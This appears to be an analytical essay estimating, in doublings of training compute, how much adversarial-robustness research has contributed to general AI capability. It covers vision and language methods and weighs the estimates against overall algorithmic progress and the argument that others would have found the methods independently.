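Adversarial training against prompt injection has probably had little direct effect on general capability, but it may contribute indirectly by allowing wider deployment. An assistant that seldom obeys instructions from strangers can more safely read a customer's inbox, which makes the product more valuable, and some of the extra revenue may pay for the next training run. The estimate below excludes this effect because no published figures connect robustness to sales.

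### How the estimate works

For each technique, the estimate multiplies the measured gain, the share of frontier models that use it, and the share of the credit that belongs to robustness research:

$$\log_2 M=\sum_i u_i\,c_i\,\log_2 m_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is the technique's gain as a multiple of training compute, $u_i$ is the share of models, $c_i$ is the share of credit, and $M$ is the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines such a gain by how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one. If it needs half as much, $m=2$ and $\log_2 m=1$, which is one doubling.

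Suppose a technique is worth one doubling of compute, half of frontier models use it, and half the credit belongs to robustness research. Robustness research then contributes $1\times0.5\times0.5=0.25$ doublings, equivalent to about 19% more compute for the average model.

Adding doublings assumes that separate gains multiply in full, which tends to overstate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to a language model, they got a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Measured in doublings, the actual gain was about two-thirds of the expected gain.

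### Vision: close to zero for current encoders

Converting ImageNet accuracy gains into compute requires knowing how much accuracy rises when compute doubles. ResNet-101 uses about twice as much compute per image as ResNet-50, and it was 1.4 points more accurate in Foret and colleagues' ordinary 200-epoch runs. At that rate, Mixup's 1.1-point gain in 300-epoch training is equivalent to 0.8 doublings of compute per image.

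The gain per doubling of compute depends heavily on the network. Going from EfficientNet-B6 to B7 also roughly doubles the computation but adds only 0.3 points, so AdvProp's 0.6-point gain on B6 would equal the gain from two doublings at that rate. But AdvProp takes seven times the compute of ordinary training, or 2.8 doublings, so by this measure it still gains less than using the same compute for a larger network. The table therefore uses Fast AdvProp, which gained 0.3 points at no extra compute.

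Each cell shows gain (in doublings) × share of models × share of credit. A dagger marks an assumed number. Gains without a dagger come from published experiments, converted at 1.4 points per doubling.

| Source of the gain | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0 | 0.8 × 0.05† × 0.5† = 0.02 | 2.2 × 0.2† × 0.5† = 0.22 |
| Adversarial images (Fast AdvProp) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.1† × 1 = 0.02 |
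| Averaging separately trained models | 0 | 0.1 × 0.2† × 0.5† = 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.4† × 0.5† = 0.10 |
| Robustness test sets as a guide to the recipe | 0† | 0.1† × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03 | 0.5† × 0.6† × 1 = 0.30 |
| Total doublings | 0 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Equivalent compute | 1.00× | 1.04× | 1.56× |

The low case assumes the published recipes are complete. SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and Perception Encoder don't describe any use of Mixup or adversarial images, so those shares are zero. The middle and high cases allow for some use in encoders whose recipes are secret. For Mixup, the high case also uses the largest loss from removing either Mixup or CutMix in the DeiT ablation, 3.1 points.

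The last source is test sets built for robustness. They aren't a training method, but they count as spillover if they led developers to better recipes. One of the three published encoder teams used them that way, which is the basis for the 0.3. Nobody has measured the resulting gain, and the vision total depends on this assumption more than on any other. Raising the assumed gain from 0.1 to 0.5 doublings, with everything else at its middle value, triples the total from 0.06 to 0.18.

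The low case could have been negative if developers had adopted robust encoders. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a "robustness tax" on image models. DensePure, a leading defence in 2022, scored 84% on clean images, a score ordinary models had reached four years earlier. This loss of capability counts here only if a frontier developer accepts it, and no developer of a flagship model is known to have done so.

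Spillover was probably larger for the ImageNet classifiers of 2021 and 2022. All four standard recipes used Mixup, so the share is 1 instead of 0.05, and Mixup alone contributes $0.8\times1\times0.5=0.4$ doublings, equivalent to about a third more compute. These classifiers were not frontier models, and later encoders mostly dropped Mixup, so little of that gain carried over to frontier models.

### Language: one unmeasured gain dominates

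ALUM, which attacks word embeddings during pretraining, is the easiest language method to convert into doublings of training steps, because Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT for longer. Going from 1 million to 1.6 million steps, or 0.68 doublings, raised BERT's MNLI accuracy by 0.5 points. ALUM scored 0.8 points higher than the longer-trained BERT after about the same training time. At that rate, ALUM's gain equals 1.1 doublings on MNLI, and 0.7 and 1.3 on the two SQuAD tests.

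The figure of about one doubling of compute overstates ALUM's value. BERT was training on repeated text, so additional ordinary steps improved it little, and matching even a small gain from ALUM took a lot of extra compute. On fresh text, the same gain would be equivalent to less compute.

There is no scaling law to use for post-training. Scaling laws relate compute to a model's loss on text, but researchers measured WARP by judges' preferences and NEFTune by win rates. Nobody has published how those scores rise with pretraining compute for the same models and judges. The gains in the last three sources below are therefore guesses, based only on the direction and rough size of the published results.

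| Source of the gain | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pretraining (ALUM) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 0.1† × 1 = 0.10 |
| Data proportions from Group DRO (DoReMi) | 0 | 0.2† × 0.1† × 1 = 0.02 | 1.1 × 0.2† × 1 = 0.22 |
| Averaging pretraining checkpoints | 0 | 0.2† × 0.5† × 0.1† = 0.01 | 0.5† × 1† × 0.2† = 0.10 |
| Averaging in post-training (WARM, WARP) | 0† | 0.2† × 0.5† × 0.5† = 0.05 | 1.0† × 1† × 0.8† = 0.80 |
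| Embedding noise in fine-tuning (NEFTune) | 0† | 0† | 0.2† × 0.5† × 0.5† = 0.05 |
| Adversarial post-training | −0.1† × 1† × 1 = −0.10 | 0† | 0† |
| Total doublings | −0.10 | 0.08 | 1.27 |
| Equivalent compute | 0.93× | 1.06× | 2.41× |

DoReMi's high figure is its net speed-up of 2.2 times over the Pile's default proportions. The middle figure is much lower because DoReMi performed only as well as proportions that Google had already tuned. Most of the credit for checkpoint averaging belongs to research on optimisation. Its gain is probably small, since averaging works much like lowering the learning rate, and Gundlach and colleagues found negligible differences between common learning-rate schedules.

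The low estimate for adversarial post-training assumes a slight loss of capability, which the published results can't rule out. It doesn't count the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-Red, so the true loss might be larger.

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Change | Language total, starting at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from averaging in post-training | 0.2 → 1.0 | 0.28 |
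| Share of models with adversarial pretraining | 0 → 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Gain from DoReMi | 0.2 → 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Share of models with averaging in post-training | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Effect of adversarial post-training | 0 → −0.1 | −0.02 |

The total depends most on the value assigned to averaging in post-training, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the high case. A value of one doubling is probably too high, since most of the individual pretraining changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested had smaller effects, and a round of WARP improved preference scores only modestly. Without averaging in post-training, the high case falls from 2.41 times to about 1.4 times.

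These totals are also small compared with the effect deployment might have. If a developer earned enough from safer agents to train its next model with 6% more compute, it would gain as much as in the whole middle case. The commenter who stressed product value may therefore have identified the larger effect, even if the other commenter was right that adversarial robustness does little for capability itself.

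### Compared with all algorithmic progress

Measuring the spillover in doublings lets us compare it with overall algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The law included a term for the year to capture improvement that model size and data couldn't explain, which the paper attributed to better algorithms. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

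At that pace, the middle case for language equals less than three weeks of progress and the high case about ten months. For vision, Ho and colleagues cite an estimated halving time of 9 months, which puts the middle case for image encoders at about half a month of progress and the high case at about six months.

Over the whole period, the language trend implies an improvement of about 22,000 times, or 14.4 doublings. Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild this figure from individual innovations and reached 3,360 times, or 11.7 doublings. They attribute 88% of those doublings to two changes: the move from LSTMs (an older type of network) to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data, usually called Chinchilla scaling.

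Both estimates cover only pretraining, so they should be compared with the pretraining part of the spillover, which is 0.03 doublings in the middle case and 0.42 in the high case.

| Yardstick | Doublings | Middle case as a share | High case as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' trend | 14.4 | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction | 11.7 | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Smaller changes within that reconstruction | 1.4 | 2% | 30% |

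The periods don't match exactly, since some of the robustness methods appeared around 2023 or were adopted later. But the comparison is good enough to show that robustness research explains very little of the progress in pretraining.

The smaller changes, such as better normalisation and position encodings, are a fairer comparison for judging robustness researchers against their peers. Together they gave only a 2.6-fold gain. Most research on training methods adds little, whatever its aim, and a few changes in architecture and scale account for nearly all of the gain.

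Even the estimates of total progress are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that statistical bias may have inflated the 22,000 figure about tenfold. They also extrapolated their own largest gain, 352 times for the transformer, from models with at most 29 million parameters to 2023 compute budgets.

Their main finding is that the biggest gains grow with compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that selection may partly explain this, since an industry that keeps scaling up will look for algorithms that work well at large scale.

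Robustness methods seem to help less as scale increases, since many of them act as regularisers and help most when data is scarce. Most of the measured gains in the tables come from models far smaller than current ones, so they probably overstate what the same methods would add to frontier models, unless their developers run short of new text.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Algorithmic progress may no longer follow the old trend. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reported how well OpenAI's base models predict a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

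Most of the robustness methods now documented in frontier models can't affect this curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Adversarial post-training and WARP also come after pretraining, so they leave the curve unchanged even if they make the finished model better or worse.

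The pretraining methods could have a visible effect on the log-perplexity trend, but it would be small. If the earlier decline came entirely from algorithms improving at Ho and colleagues' rate of 1.5 doublings a year, each doubling would lower log-perplexity by about 0.015. Even the high case of 0.42 doublings would then lower it by only 0.006, or 4% of one year's fall at the new rate. If OpenAI's compute also grew in those years, each doubling lowered log-perplexity by less, and the share would be smaller.

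The LessWrong user gw (2026) also offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Two years of accumulated research and a backlog of unused compute would then have taken effect almost at once. This could explain the gains without robustness research, but OpenAI hasn't published the methods behind them, so robustness research may still have contributed.

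### Why correlated scores don't measure spillover

One alternative to the calculation is to check whether more robust models are also more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues did this for a set of chat models by comparing their robustness scores with a capability score that combined 12 ordinary benchmarks.

| Robustness test | How its makers produced the inputs | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
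|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | People wrote examples to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and other edits to GLUE questions | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word-level attacks | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | A language model searched for jailbreaks | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | A program used gradients to find harmful suffixes | −28.4% | −9.2% |

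For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ANLI is at least as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability benchmark. The original GLUE tasks had a correlation of 61.7%, so the altered questions in AdvGLUE hardly changed what the test measured.

Ren and colleagues conclude that static adversarial tests mostly track capability and that dynamic attacks measure something else. The pattern is clear, but "dynamic" is a loose label for the three jailbreak tests, because their attacks were prepared in advance and not adapted to each model. The skill each test measures may matter more than whether its attacks are static or dynamic. A model does well on ANLI by understanding a tricky sentence, but on a jailbreak test by refusing a harmful request. A more capable model may simply be better at carrying out that request.

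None of these correlations shows that robustness methods caused capability. Training compute is an obvious common cause. If one developer trains a model with ten times the compute of another developer's and uses no robustness method, its model will probably do better on both MMLU and ANLI. Across a few dozen models that differ in compute like this, the two scores would be strongly correlated even if robustness methods added nothing to capability.

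A negative correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. Rebuffi and colleagues made an image classifier about one percentage point more accurate by training it partly on adversarial images, but when using its token for clean images, it still failed against almost every attack. A table of finished models would list it as accurate and fragile, and only an ablation would show that adversarial training had made it more accurate.

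### Would someone have found these methods anyway?

A critic could argue that the spillover was close to zero even if every number above is correct, because other researchers would soon have found the useful methods. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano making this argument about learning from human feedback. He thought others were increasingly certain to develop it, and that incidental capability gains from safety research should be "a small part of total progress".

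If someone else would later have discovered a method independently, the gain from discovering it earlier is temporary. For example, if weight averaging in post-training is worth 0.05 doublings and someone else would have introduced it two years later, robustness research deserves credit for the gain only during those two years. The shares of credit in the tables are based on where an idea actually came from, not on whether or when someone else would have found it.

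The history of these methods gives the objection considerable support, because in each case people who wanted capability had another way to get about the same gain. RandAugment matched AugMix's clean accuracy on ResNet-50 and appeared slightly earlier. Random noise replaced computed attacks on word embeddings. Developers chose data proportions by regression and scaling laws without needing Group DRO, and they were averaging checkpoints before anyone applied the idea to distribution shift.

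WARM is stronger evidence of spillover, because it started from a problem that robustness research had studied for years. Mixup falls in between, since resisting attacks was one of its aims, but it was such a simple way to raise accuracy that someone would probably have tried it anyway.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls the argument from independent discovery dangerous and holds that speeding up AI does more harm than it appears to. This view has some merit, because an advance that arrives early can attract money and researchers that may stay after the original head start has gone. But in the middle case, the head start for language is less than three weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress, and only a very strong knock-on effect would turn that into many months.

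The LessWrong commenter who asked for numbers also offered a guess in a comment on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*: if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects on capability, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The middle case for pretraining, at 0.2% to 0.3% of the total, fits that guess. The high case does not, even though it covers only robustness research.

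### What secret use could add

Closed laboratories may use these methods without saying so, which is the strongest objection to a low estimate. Most of the zeros in the tables are based on published training recipes, but developers disclose the least about the recipes for the most capable models.

If every frontier developer had secretly used both ALUM and DoReMi and obtained the full published gains, the high case for language would rise from 1.27 doublings to about 3, equivalent to eight times the compute. In principle, secret use could therefore matter more than any other unknown.

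The capability spillover is unlikely to matter much in practice. ALUM's gain depended on repeated text and DoReMi's on crude default data proportions, and a leading laboratory can usually avoid both. A laboratory that tested either method would probably measure a much smaller benefit than the published one and might well reject the method.

Secrecy could also hide losses. If a company found that adversarial post-training lowered its model's mathematics scores by half a point and shipped the model anyway, outsiders would have no way to tell. The low case assumes a loss worth a tenth of a doubling, but the total would be further below zero if a developer accepted a larger loss to improve security.
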